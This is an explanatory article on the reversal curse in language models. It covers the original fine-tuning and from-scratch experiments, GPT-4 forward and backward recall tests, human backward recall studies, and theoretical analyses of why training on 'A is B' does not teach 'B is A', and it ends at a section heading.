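# The reversal curse and the limits of generalization from stated facts in language models

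## What does it mean for a language model to have learned a fact?

The reversal curse is the failure of large language models, when trained on a fact in one order ("A is B"), to reliably produce it in the other ("B is A"). *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave the effect its name. For example, a model may learn from its training text that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space, yet fail to answer "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" In a related failure, models often cannot combine two facts learned from separate texts to answer a question unless they write out the step in between. Both failures bear on how much a model learns from its training text.

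### How a model predicts text

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words, but in other languages they tend to be smaller. In *Speech and Language Processing*, for example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title.

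Take the invented sentence "Alice's husband is Bob", and suppose it splits into five tokens: "Alice", "'s", "husband", "is" and "Bob". The model computes the probability of the sentence by multiplying five numbers. They are the probability of "Alice" at the start of a text, of "'s" after "Alice", of "husband" after "Alice's", of "is" after "Alice's husband", and of "Bob" after "Alice's husband is". For a text x of any length the rule is

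P(x) = ∏ P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the token in position i, the upright bar means "given", and ∏ stands for multiplication over all positions. A model that predicts each token from the tokens before it is autoregressive, as most large language models are. To write text, it picks a token, adds it to what is already there, and predicts again. In the sentence about Alice, then, the model has to predict Bob from Alice, and at no point does it have to predict Alice from Bob.

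Training uses the same probabilities. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, the training program calculates the error, or loss, at each position by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. If the model gave "Bob" one chance in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6; at one chance in two, it is about 0.7. The program then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss. Nobody labels the sentence as a fact or explains that "husband" links two people, so the model can learn about marriage only by getting better at predicting tokens.

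Pretraining is the first and by far the largest round of training, and it uses text mostly from the web. Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of texts, and in its basic form it keeps the same next-token loss. Companies use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. In experiments on facts, researchers can use it to add a few dozen new facts to a trained model and see what the model can then do with them.

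### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

After training, the model no longer has access to the sentence about Alice, and only the sentence's effect on the weights remains. A fact can also appear in the prompt, the text the model is currently processing. Such a fact is "in context", and it does not change the weights.

The reversal curse concerns facts that a model learned in training rather than facts in its prompt. Berglund and colleagues put single facts into the prompts of four sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and asked for them in the opposite order. The models answered correctly between 97 and 100 percent of the time.

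A model can hold a claim more firmly after fine-tuning on it than after reading it in the prompt. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B a series of false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F (the correct temperature is 350 °F). One version of the model read the claim in its prompt. Another was fine-tuned on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. Both versions applied most of the claims in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. But when the researchers told the model to reason from first principles, or had a second model argue against it, the prompted version often dropped the claim, while the fine-tuned version mostly kept it. Fine-tuning was less reliable for claims that contradict basic science, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity.

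The two versions also differ in whether they attribute the fact to a source. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that when the small model Qwen3-8B goes along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always names the prompt as the source. A model fine-tuned on the fact usually asserts it as its own knowledge. Training can reduce this difference. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned the model on documents about ten thousand false facts, with the relevant fact in the prompt each time. On simple questions about new facts in the prompt, the share of answers that used the fact without mentioning its source rose from 9 to 86 percent. An ordinary model, though, can more easily use a fact in reverse when it is in the prompt than when it is in the weights, and it also gives up the fact more easily.

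### The parts of a fact, and the questions about it

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) represents a fact as a triple of source, relation and target. In "Alice's husband is Bob", Alice is the source, "husband" the relation and Bob the target. The source is whichever person the training text mentions first, so if the model had trained on "Bob is the husband of Alice", Bob would be the source. A forward question gives the source and asks for the target ("Who is Alice's husband?"). A reverse question gives the target and asks for the source ("Whose husband is Bob?").

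A reverse question is a fair test only if it has one correct answer. "Alice was born in Paris" does not give a unique answer to "Who was born in Paris?", since many other people were born there too. The choice of facts therefore matters, and Berglund and colleagues used descriptions meant to fit one person each.

Some questions require more than one fact. Suppose a model has learned from one text that Alice's husband is Bob and from another that Bob was born in Lyon, and someone asks where Alice's husband was born. The model may write out both facts before it answers, which is called a chain of thought. Once it has written "Bob", the name is in context, and the model can use it to recall where Bob was born. If the model has to answer at once, it must find both facts and combine them internally before it produces the first word of the answer, which is called latent reasoning. An experiment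 that allows written steps therefore measures a different ability from one that forbids them, even when the question is the same.

### Why experimenters invent facts

Nobody knows in which orders a model's training data stated a real fact. Suppose a model correctly names Tom Cruise as the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer. It may have inferred this from a sentence that named Cruise first, or it may have trained on a page that named his mother first. A wrong answer is just as hard to interpret. Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4 on real celebrities and their parents, but called their conclusions from that test tentative for this reason.

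The difficulty would remain even with access to the training data. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, consider it nearly impossible to estimate how much exposure a model has had to a particular fact at the scale of modern training sets. Filtering out known questions does not help much either. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, point out that a question about Abraham Lincoln's birthplace might remain in the data in other words, in French or in broken English, and a model could then answer because it had memorized the question.

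Using invented people avoids these problems. Berglund and colleagues made up celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time", so the fact about her appears in the model's training data only in the order they chose. Allen-Zhu and Li went further and trained small models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. They drew most of the attributes at random, so a person's name gives no clue to their birthday or university. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts these biographies so that no fact follows from any other, which means a correct answer has to come from recall rather than inference.

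Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that models may generalize differently about facts that another model made up, and because of cost they tested only fine-tuning, not pretraining. Their results on a few dozen invented celebrities show what a training procedure does under controlled conditions, but not how often the same failure occurs in a model trained on most well-known facts many times and in every order.

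### Two ways of measuring

Exact-match accuracy is the share of questions for which the model's answer matches the correct answer word for word. Experimenters often set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero, so that it always picks the most probable token. The measure is strict; Allen-Zhu and Li, for instance, gave no credit for synonyms or partial answers. Exact match also favours short answers, since a name is easier to reproduce exactly than a description, and it misses slow progress. If training raises the probability of the right name from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model will still output something else and score zero.

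Such changes can be measured with the log-probability of the right answer, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it (about −13.8 for one in a million and −6.9 for one in a thousand). A rise in this number is not enough to show that the model has learned the fact, because fine-tuning on thirty invented names can make all thirty more likely, whatever the question. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the right name with a random name from the same set. They averaged over ten wordings that the model had not seen in training and used statistical tests to check whether the right names scored higher. If they do not, the model's predictions show no trace of the fact in that direction, which is a much stronger result than a wrong answer.

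Researchers can also use log-probabilities to track how a model learns a fact during training. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about invented subjects into the pretraining data of OLMo, an open model, and measured the effect after every step. Each time the model trained on a passage, the probability it assigned to the passage's facts rose immediately, and the gain then faded as training continued on other text. In this picture, a model learns a fact by accumulating many small gains faster than it loses them, rather than at a single moment.

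### Reciting a sentence and knowing a fact

Researchers have often counted a fact as known if the model fills in a blank correctly. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model can pass this test and still contradict itself, since it may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. The paper takes a much stricter standard from the philosophy of knowledge, under which a model fully believes a statement only if it also believes everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it. By that standard, a model that names Bob as Alice's husband but cannot say whose husband Bob is does not fully believe that Bob is Alice's husband. The standard is surely too strict, since no human believes everything that follows from their beliefs. A looser version, which the paper traces to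 the philosopher J. L. Austin, requires belief only in the relevant consequences. The same fact in the other order is probably as relevant as any consequence, so the model in this example would likely fail the looser standard too.

A language model can reproduce facts from its training text almost perfectly and still fail to answer most questions about them. Allen-Zhu and Li first trained a model on one biography per person until it predicted the opening token of each attribute with more than 99 percent accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the same questions about the other half. It answered 9.7 percent correctly on average. Accuracy was highest, at 33 percent, for the date of birth, which always came straight after the name in these biographies. When each person had five biographies instead, with different wording and shuffled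 sentences, average accuracy rose to 96.6 percent.

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the reason by training simple classifiers to read a person's attributes from the network's internal state at various points in a biography. With one biography per person, the classifiers could barely read the employer until just before the text named it. The model had apparently linked the employer to everything earlier in the passage, such as the birthday and university, rather than to the person. With varied and shuffled biographies, the classifiers could read all six attributes from the name onwards. These questions all ran in the easy, forward direction, giving the person and asking for the attribute. Even so, a model that recited the biographies perfectly could not always use the facts in them, and whether it could depended mostly on variety in the training text.

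Chang and colleagues found a similar gradation when they measured log-probabilities. After each encounter with a passage, the model's log-probability rose most for the exact wording, less for a paraphrase, and least for conclusions that combine several of the passage's sentences. When the passage was worded differently each time, the gap between exact wording and paraphrase almost vanished.

What counts as learned also depends on whether the model has to produce the answer or only recognize it. Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and found that the models could tell a true statement from a false one before they could supply the answer. When the researchers later changed the answer in the training text, the models switched to the new one but still confirmed the old one as well.

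### Meaning or continuation

A model trained on a statement might learn what the statement means, or only how to continue similar text. If it learns the meaning, training on "Alice's husband is Bob" should enable it to use the fact that these two people are married in any wording, order or language. That would be meaning-level generalization. If it learns only continuations, training makes "Bob" more probable after openings that resemble "Alice's husband is", and more varied training text only widens the range of openings that work. Success on forward questions is consistent with both accounts. Reverse questions distinguish between them better because they keep the meaning of the fact but change what the model has to predict.

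The same uncertainty applies to values, because developers teach models how to behave partly by training them on text that describes good behaviour. A model that had learned only to continue such text might produce correct statements of its values but fail to act on them in situations the text didn't describe.

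## What did the original reversal experiments find?

In September 2023, Berglund and colleagues published three experiments in which they asked language models reverse questions. In two, they fine-tuned models on invented material and then tested them on it. In the other, they asked existing models about real celebrities and their parents.

### Invented celebrities

For the first experiment, the researchers used GPT-4 to invent 90 people, each with a one-line description, and divided them at random into three groups of 30. In the name-first group, the training text always put the name before the description ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"). In the description-first group, the order was reversed ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"). The text about the remaining 30 people gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents. The researchers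 never tested the models on these 30, but included them so that a model could learn that a fact stated in one order often appears in the other as well.

Every fact appeared in 30 wordings for each order in which it was stated, for a total of 3,600 one-sentence documents. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on all of them and then asked about each fact in ten new wordings.

The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did well when the question followed the trained order. Given a description from the description-first group, it produced the right name 96.7 percent of the time. Given a name from the name-first group, it produced the right description 50.0 percent of the time. The second score is lower partly because the scoring required an exact match, which is harder to achieve with a description than with a name.

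On reverse questions, the same model scored 0.0 percent for the name-first group and 0.1 percent for the description-first group. Random guessing among the 30 names in the name-first group would have scored about 3 percent. The model may have scored below chance because it had learned to follow a description with a name from the description-first group, and those names are always wrong for the other group's descriptions.

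### The test on log-probabilities

Berglund and colleagues also compared the log-probability of the correct name for each description in the name-first group with that of a random wrong name. They made this comparison for four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each size three times.

In one run of the largest model, the correct names had an average log-probability of −10.47, or roughly one chance in 35,000, and the random names had an average of −10.28, or roughly one in 29,000. For each run, the researchers tested whether the two sets of scores differed in their average and in their overall distribution. By the usual convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one as large less than 5 percent of the time. None of the 12 runs showed a significant difference. The lowest figure was 7 percent, in a run where the random names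 scored higher.

The right name scored slightly below the random one in 11 of the 12 runs, but the safest reading is that training on "A is B" made "B is A" neither detectably more likely nor detectably less likely. Such a lopsided result would rarely happen by chance if the runs were independent, but all 12 used the same 30 facts, so any quirk in how those names fit those descriptions could shift every run the same way. If some of the random names came from the description-first group, that would also raise their scores, since the model had practised giving those names after descriptions.

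A test on 30 facts could miss a very small rise in the right name's probability, but it would be very unlikely to miss a rise like the one in the trained direction, where fine-tuning made invented names the model's first choice. The result is also narrower than in some later summaries. The test compared the right name with other names, all of which the model had seen in fine-tuning, whereas *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), for instance, describes the right name as no likelier than any other random words.

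### Celebrities and their parents

In the second experiment, Berglund and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with real facts. They asked GPT-4 to name the mothers and fathers of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. It succeeded 79 percent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked GPT-4 to name a child of each of these parents, and it named the celebrity in 33 percent of cases. For example, it could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son.

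The two percentages have different bases. The 79 percent covers every question about a parent, while the 33 percent covers only the parents GPT-4 had named correctly. On those 1,573 pairs, GPT-4 therefore scored 100 percent in one direction and 33 percent in the other. This selection also excludes any pair that GPT-4 could link only from parent to celebrity, so the experiment could not have found an asymmetry in that direction.

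The researchers scored the reverse questions generously. Because a parent may have several children and GPT-4 might correctly name a sibling of the celebrity, they asked each question ten times, with some randomness in GPT-4's choice of words, and counted a success if the celebrity's name came up at least once. A note to the paper's graph gives GPT-4's score as 28 percent instead. The researchers do not explain the difference, but the graph shows GPT-3.5's average over ten answers, so 28 percent is probably GPT-4's average over ten answers also.

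The researchers suspect that GPT-4's training text more often named the celebrity before the parent, which would fit the reversal curse, but they could not check this without access to the text. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI may have fine-tuned GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals, which could affect questions about an obscure parent more than questions about a film star. Berglund and colleagues therefore repeated the test on Meta's Llama-1 models, which had received no such fine-tuning. Every Llama-1 model was also much better at naming the parent than the child. The researchers also warn that a small change in the prompt might raise the scores.

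Some of the gap may arise because a parent with a common name shares it with many other people, whereas "Tom Cruise" nearly always means the actor. For all these reasons, the celebrity test is best read as a sign that the effect occurs in real models, while the first experiment provides most of the evidence for it.

### Instructions in two orders

The third experiment used instructions instead of facts about people. Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland, two of the paper's authors, had come across the reversal effect during an earlier project and designed the first version of this test.

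The researchers wrote 1,100 question-answer pairs, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web". They trained one set of Llama-1 models on instructions that put the question first (answer this question with "Charlotte's Web") and another set on instructions that put the answer first (answer with "Charlotte's Web" when you see this question). For 1,000 of the pairs, the training text also included an example of the question followed by its answer. The researchers then asked the models the other 100 questions and checked whether they followed the instructions.

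Models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters all answered correctly more than 80 percent of the time when the instruction in training had put the question before the answer. When the answer came first, accuracy stayed below 7 percent throughout training and showed no sign of improving. The authors attribute these few correct answers to chance, since a model can sometimes be right by giving an answer from its training text that happens to suit the question.

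In this experiment, the models had 1,000 demonstrations of how to follow the instructions, far more help than the 30 facts stated in both orders in the first experiment. They still could not follow an instruction in which the answer came before the question.

### What did not help, and what remained open

Berglund and colleagues tried larger models, a different model family and different training settings, but none of these improved performance on reverse questions. Their standard design also included paraphrases and examples stated in both orders, which made no visible difference.

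The researchers also built a larger training set of 40,000 documents, with 100 facts in each group and 100 wordings of each fact. The smallest GPT-3 model then answered 99.9 percent of forward questions about the description-first group, but still got no reverse questions right in either group. In another variation, they taught a Llama-1 model a single fact in 30 wordings using prompt tuning, which trains a set of numbers placed in front of the input and leaves the network's weights unchanged. Given the matching description, the model assigned the right name no higher a probability than it did when given an unrelated prompt.

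The authors acknowledged that a negative result is hard to prove, because some untried setup might avoid the failure. They tested only fine-tuning, although other researchers had found signs of the same asymmetry in pretraining using a different method. They did not test other kinds of reversible statement, such as "the cup is on the table" and "the table is under the cup". They also did not know how much the effect matters in practice, since web text states many well-known facts in both orders. They expected it to matter most for people and things that the training data rarely mentions.

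The more exact claim in "The Reversal Curse" is that the models failed to learn a pattern in text. People often state a fact in both orders, sometimes within a single document, so a good learner trained on one order should come to expect the other, but the models in these experiments did not. The paper also describes this as a failure of logic, because "B is A" follows from "A is B", but adds that this is a simplification. Training teaches a model to predict what people would write, so a model might in principle have drawn the inference and still not state it.

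### Models trained from scratch

A few days after Berglund and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li published the same finding in models they had trained from scratch. Their paper, Part 3.2 of the *Physics of Language Models* series, uses their invented biographies of 100,000 people. Each biography gives the person's name first, then their date of birth, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. Asking for the name of a person with given attributes is therefore a reverse question, which they call an inverse search.

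There were ten kinds of reverse question. The one with the fewest clues gave only a date of birth and asked for the full name, while the easiest gave all six attributes and asked only for the first name. Some questions had more than one correct answer, because 100,000 people shared 67,200 possible birth dates, but a model able to search its knowledge would still have scored well above zero.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained the models to answer these questions for half of the people and tested them on the other half. In one version, they added the questions after pretraining. In the other, they mixed the questions with the biographies from the start, which had given better results in their earlier tests of forward questions. Accuracy on the second half was close to zero in both versions, even on the easiest question. It was still close to zero with the varied and shuffled biographies that had made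 forward questions easy.

Accuracy rose only when Allen-Zhu and Li rewrote the biographies to put at least one attribute before the name, as in a biography that says "The person was born on October 2, 1996" and gives the name in a later sentence. They point out that the question then follows the order of the training text, so it is no longer a reverse question.

Berglund and colleagues had added facts to a finished GPT-3 model, so fine-tuning might have caused the failure to reverse them. In this experiment, the models learned everything in the same way. They also had far more opportunity to learn to reverse facts, because they saw facts about 50,000 people in both directions, compared with 30 people in the GPT-3 experiment. This practice did not help them reverse facts about anyone else.

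Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that generative language models of any size "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period", but they tested a fairly narrow range of sizes. Their main models were as small as GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with about 124 million parameters, and their largest were about 5.5 times bigger. They argue that clean, invented data makes larger models unnecessary, and they got the same result with data on up to 5 million people and with three types of network. The evidence on much larger models came from Berglund and colleagues, who only fine-tuned them. Neither paper trained a large model from scratch on facts in a controlled order.

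### Forward and backward recall in GPT-4

Allen-Zhu and Li also looked for the effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using material with a fixed order. They asked for the sentence before or after a given sentence in Jane Austen's novels, for example, and for the first or last character of a common Chinese idiom. Allen-Zhu and Li report these scores for GPT-4:

| Task | Forward (%) | Reverse (%) |
|---|---|---|
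| Next or previous sentence in *Pride and Prejudice* | 65.9 | 0.8 |
| Birth date of a named celebrity, or name of a celebrity from the birth date, city and occupation | 99 | 42 |
| Last or first character of a four-character Chinese idiom | 90.6 | 17.6 |
| Second or first line of a famous Chinese couplet | 66.5 | 7.3 |

The pattern held in all six of Austen's novels, where GPT-4 never found more than 1 percent of the previous sentences. With idioms, the score was 17.6 percent when the first character was missing, 36.1 percent for the second, 76.7 percent for the third and 90.6 percent for the fourth.

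As in the celebrity experiment, the authors did not know what GPT-4 had trained on, which weakens these tests. The relatively high score for celebrities may reflect web pages that list people by date of birth. The comparison with human ability is also imprecise. Few people could supply the previous or next sentence in a novel. The authors chose the idioms as a task that people find easy. They estimated that an average Chinese person with a middle-school education would get more than 80 percent of the first characters right, but they did not test anyone.

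### Facts the models could recall but not use

Reversal was one of several tasks the models could not do with facts they had memorized. In other tests, Allen-Zhu and Li gave the person's name, which is the easy direction, but asked for something other than the attribute as stated in the biography.

Models could fail even when asked for only part of an attribute. Allen-Zhu and Li describe a model that could give everyone's full date of birth but only about 20 percent of birth years when asked for the year alone. The biographies always put the month and day first, and the model apparently had to produce them before it could give the year. The order in which a question asked for two attributes could matter in the same way. A model trained on biographies that always named the employer before the city where the person worked correctly answered 98 percent of questions that asked for the employer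 and then the city, but only 5 percent when the order was reversed. Shuffling the sentences in the training text largely removed this second problem.

Other questions required a small calculation. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model that knew almost everyone's birth month to say whether the month was even-numbered. After training on 10,000 people, its direct answers about other people were right 75.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When it wrote down the month before answering, it was right 94.2 percent of the time. Training on 50,000 people raised the accuracy of direct answers to 95.3 percent, so the model could learn to answer directly, but this took tens of thousands of examples even though there are only twelve months.

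Comparisons were harder. The researchers gave each of 100 university subjects an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99 and asked the model which of two people had studied the luckier subject. After training on 50,000 people, the model's direct answers were 53.9 percent correct, little better than guessing. When it first wrote down both subjects, it scored 99.6 percent. When half of the training examples had the subjects written out, its direct answers were still only 55.0 percent correct.

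Allen-Zhu and Li write that direct comparison of subjects barely beats guessing even after training on 2.5 million people, but their table shows higher accuracy than that suggests, at about 70 percent. When the model was asked how far apart the two subjects' scores were, the accuracy of its direct answers stayed near the 1 percent expected from guessing, compared with 79 percent when it wrote down the subjects first. These results support the claim that written steps make stored facts far easier to use, but not the stronger claim in Allen-Zhu and Li's slides that using facts without such steps is impossible.

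GPT-4 had similar trouble with real people. It could state the birth dates of 99 percent of 4,779 celebrities, but when it had to answer yes or no immediately, it was right about whether they were born in an even month only 50.7 percent of the time. It correctly judged which of two people was born earlier in 81.6 percent of pairs overall, but in only 52.3 percent of pairs born between 1900 and 1910, perhaps because knowing roughly when someone lived doesn't help when the dates are so close. GPT-4 could tell whether the sum of two small numbers in its prompt was even without writing the sum down. It had difficulty only when it first had to recall the number from its weights. Allen-Zhu and Li still found examples of these failures in GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B in October 2024.

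Written steps help here because the question contains the name. The model can use the name to recall the birth month, write it down, and then easily answer the question. A reverse question gives the model no such starting point because the name is missing. The Bible is an exception consistent with this explanation. GPT-4 could often find the verse before a given verse by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting one, and recalling the text for the new number. Web pages print verse numbers both before and after the text, so the model has probably seen the information for each step in the order it needs during training.

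### Backward recall in people

People also find some things harder to recall in reverse. Berglund and colleagues give the example of the alphabet, which most people recite more slowly backwards. However, the researchers know of no human effect as stark as the one in their first experiment.

Psychologists have studied backward recall mostly with lists of digits. Norris, Hall and Gathercole (2019), in *How do we perform backward serial recall?*, gave people lists as long as each person could reliably remember and timed them as they repeated the digits forwards or backwards. On lists they recalled perfectly, people took about 0.49 seconds per spoken digit going forwards and 0.83 seconds going backwards. Backward recall is usually less accurate too, although several earlier studies reviewed in the paper found no difference. When people remembered a sequence of positions on a screen instead of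 digits, they were almost as fast backwards as forwards.

Memory for pairs of words is a closer parallel to the reversal curse than memory for digit lists. People hold digit lists in mind for a few seconds, much as a model has a fact in its prompt, and models can reverse facts in the prompt. In word-pair experiments, people study pairs and later have to recall one word when they see the other. *Associative symmetry and memory theory* (Kahana, 2002), a review of this research, reports that the vast majority of early studies found no significant difference between recalling the second word from the first and the first from the second.

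Such studies may overstate people's ability to reverse what they learn, because someone who sees two words together can rehearse them in both orders. *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training* (Navarro and Wasserman, 2025) describes a review of 37 studies of a related ability, learning to match one picture or symbol to another. In nearly all of them, the review found, participants saw the items together or received instructions that hinted at a two-way link.

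Navarro and Wasserman designed an experiment to avoid these problems. Participants saw a picture and learned from feedback which of two others went with it. If B was the correct choice after A, then A was never the correct choice after B, although A appeared as the wrong option after B on some trials. Participants who had learned only the link from A to B would have no special difficulty with those trials, but those who had also formed the reverse link would be drawn to the wrong answer.

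Participants did worse when the reverse link was misleading, choosing correctly on 54 percent of those trials and 71 percent of comparable trials where it was not. When the researchers added a one-second gap, so that the first picture disappeared before the others came up, the scores were 58 and 75 percent. The difference appeared in 19 of the 20 people in the first version and 18 of the 20 in the second. Pigeons in an earlier experiment by the same researchers showed no such difference, and most attempts to find reverse links in other animals have failed.

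The people in this experiment formed reverse links without any training in that direction, even though those links led them to give fewer correct answers. They only had to choose between two pictures, which is easier than producing a name from memory. But the log-probability test on GPT-3 also compared a right answer with a wrong one, and the models did not assign a higher probability to the right name.

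## Why does learning a fact in one order not teach the other?

Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" makes "Bob" more probable after "Alice's husband is". The model never has to predict "Alice" from text that mentions Bob, so training doesn't adjust the weights towards answering "Whose husband is Bob?".

This informal account is right but incomplete. Training doesn't require the model to predict paraphrases of the sentence either, but models often get better at predicting them anyway, because they use the same weights for many predictions. A full explanation has to show why an update that helps with a paraphrase does not help with the reverse question.

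### One update, worked by hand

The calculation is easy to follow in a very small model that learns about two invented couples, Alice and Bob, and Carol and Dan. Each fact is two tokens long, so the model reads one name and predicts the partner's. It represents each name as a one-hot vector, a list of four numbers with a 1 in that name's place and 0 everywhere else. Its only weights are a matrix W, with a column for each name it can read and a row for each name it can predict. Multiplying W by the vector x of the name the model reads gives that name's column, which contains the scores of the four possible answers. To turn the scores into probabilities p, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total.

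Let y be the one-hot vector of the correct answer. The slope of the loss with respect to the scores works out as p − y. Since the scores are Wx, a training step of size η changes the weights by

ΔW = η (y − p) xᵀ

The change is the correct output minus the predicted output, multiplied by the input x. Because x is 0 everywhere except at the name the model has just read, the step changes only that name's column.

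Suppose all the weights start at 0, so that every name has a probability of 25 percent, and η is 1. One step on "Alice → Bob" adds 0.75 to Bob's score in the Alice column and subtracts 0.25 from the other three scores there. The probability of Bob given Alice rises from 25 to about 48 percent. After one step each on "Alice → Bob", "Carol → Dan" and "Dan → Carol", W looks like this:

| Name predicted | Reading Alice | Reading Bob | Reading Carol | Reading Dan |
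|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Bob | 0.75 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Carol | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Dan | −0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

The Bob column still holds four zeros, and a million more training steps would not change them, because Bob has appeared only as an answer. When the model reads "Bob", it gives Alice a probability of exactly 25 percent, the same as before training. Learning about Carol and Dan in both orders made no difference. Berglund and colleagues found similar results in their GPT-3 experiment, where training on a fact in one order did not make the correct name more likely in the other, and training on other facts in both orders did not help.

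Bob's row did change, since it holds the scores for Bob as an answer. But this model uses one set of numbers to read Bob's name and a separate set to predict it, and nothing connects the two.

### A proof for small transformers

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved results of this kind for two simple models. Their first model is close to the one above, but each name has a random vector instead of a one-hot vector. Random vectors overlap slightly, so a step on Alice also shifts the scores that the model computes when it reads Bob. With enough dimensions, however, random vectors are almost at right angles to each other, and very little leaks across. The theorem puts a limit on the leak:

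L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

Here L is the training loss, L_rev is the loss on a reverse question missing from the training data, and t is the training time. The number ε can be as small as one likes if the vectors have enough dimensions. With ε at 0.01, training could cut L to a thousandth of its starting value and L_rev would still be at least 93 percent of its starting value. This holds even though the training data give all the other facts in both orders.

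The second model is a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, with a single layer. Each fact has three tokens: a name, an arrow for the relation, and another name. A second arrow stands for the inverse relation. As training continues, the probability of each trained answer approaches 1, while the probability of a reverse answer never rises above chance, which is one divided by the size of the vocabulary. As in the table, this happens because the weights the model would use to answer from Bob never change.

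The proof depends on strong assumptions. In this transformer, the last token is always the arrow and cannot attend to itself, so the prediction depends only on the name, not on the relation. Such a model could not learn from any number of examples that one relation is the inverse of another, so the proof does not show what happens in a model that can.

To check their results on more realistic networks, Zhu and colleagues trained 24-layer transformers based on GPT-2's design. The training data gave 140 pairs in both directions and 60 in only one. Over ten runs, the models learned the training data almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on the missing directions. The researchers also gave the trained network single names and recorded its scores for the possible partners. The scores were large for every direction in the training data and close to zero for the missing ones. Results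 were similar for networks of other depths and for names of several tokens.

The same kind of network could reverse a fact when the fact was in context. Zhu and colleagues trained it on sentences that gave a fact and then its reverse, and it learned to complete the reverse for new combinations of names. The missing name was among the tokens the model read, so the model only had to copy it.

### When names share weights

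In real networks, the path from input to output runs through several matrices, and different names share many weights. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, study a one-layer transformer in which W is the product of two trained matrices. A training step on "Alice's husband is Bob" can alter what this model predicts from Bob, because one of the two matrices helps produce every output. Explaining the reversal curse in this model therefore requires a different argument from the earlier one, which relied on the step leaving Bob's column of W untouched.

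Many versions of W fit the training facts equally well. Earlier research showed that, in a model like this one, training tends towards the version with the smallest nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly each of its independent patterns contributes. It is small when a few simple patterns account for all the numbers in the matrix.

The model gives each person a one-hot vector and "husband" another. The vector for "wife" is the negative of the one for "husband", so the model has the opposition between the two relations from the start. It computes its scores by giving equal weight to the person s and the relation r:

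scores = ½ W z_s + ½ W z_r

where z stands for the vector. Ma and colleagues call the correct answer's score minus a wrong answer's score the margin. They look for the W with the smallest nuclear norm that gives every training fact a margin of at least 1.

By their Theorem 3.3, a model trained only on forward facts has a margin of exactly zero between the right source and any other possible source on a reverse question. Given "Bob" and "wife", it scores all the wives equally, even though its vectors already represent "wife" as the opposite of "husband".

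In Theorem 3.4, the training data also includes "identity" sentences, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". The right source then has a positive margin over every other name, so the model correctly answers reverse questions that were not in its training data.

In a simplified version of the calculation with one couple, the columns of W stand for reading Alice and reading Bob, and the rows for predicting Alice and predicting Bob. The forward fact puts a 1 in the bottom left corner, and the reverse fact would be a number g in the top right. If the other two entries are 0, the nuclear norm is 1 + |g|, which is smallest when g is 0, so the model does not store the reverse fact.

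The identity sentences put a 1 in each of the other two entries of W, so its rows become (1, g) and (1, 1). For g between 0 and 1, the nuclear norm is √(4 + (1 − g)²). It falls from 2.24 when g is 0 to 2 when g is 1, so storing the reverse fact now makes the matrix simpler. When g is 1, all four entries are the same, and a single pattern, roughly "Alice and Bob belong together", accounts for them. The relation then determines which of the two to name, because "husband" raises the scores of all the husbands and "wife" raises those of all the wives.

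The theorems describe the best solution to this problem, but the earlier result guarantees only that training moves towards a candidate solution, which may not be the best one. Ma and colleagues therefore trained the one-layer model on ten couples, and its weights matched the predicted pattern both with and without the identity sentences.

### The test on a Llama model

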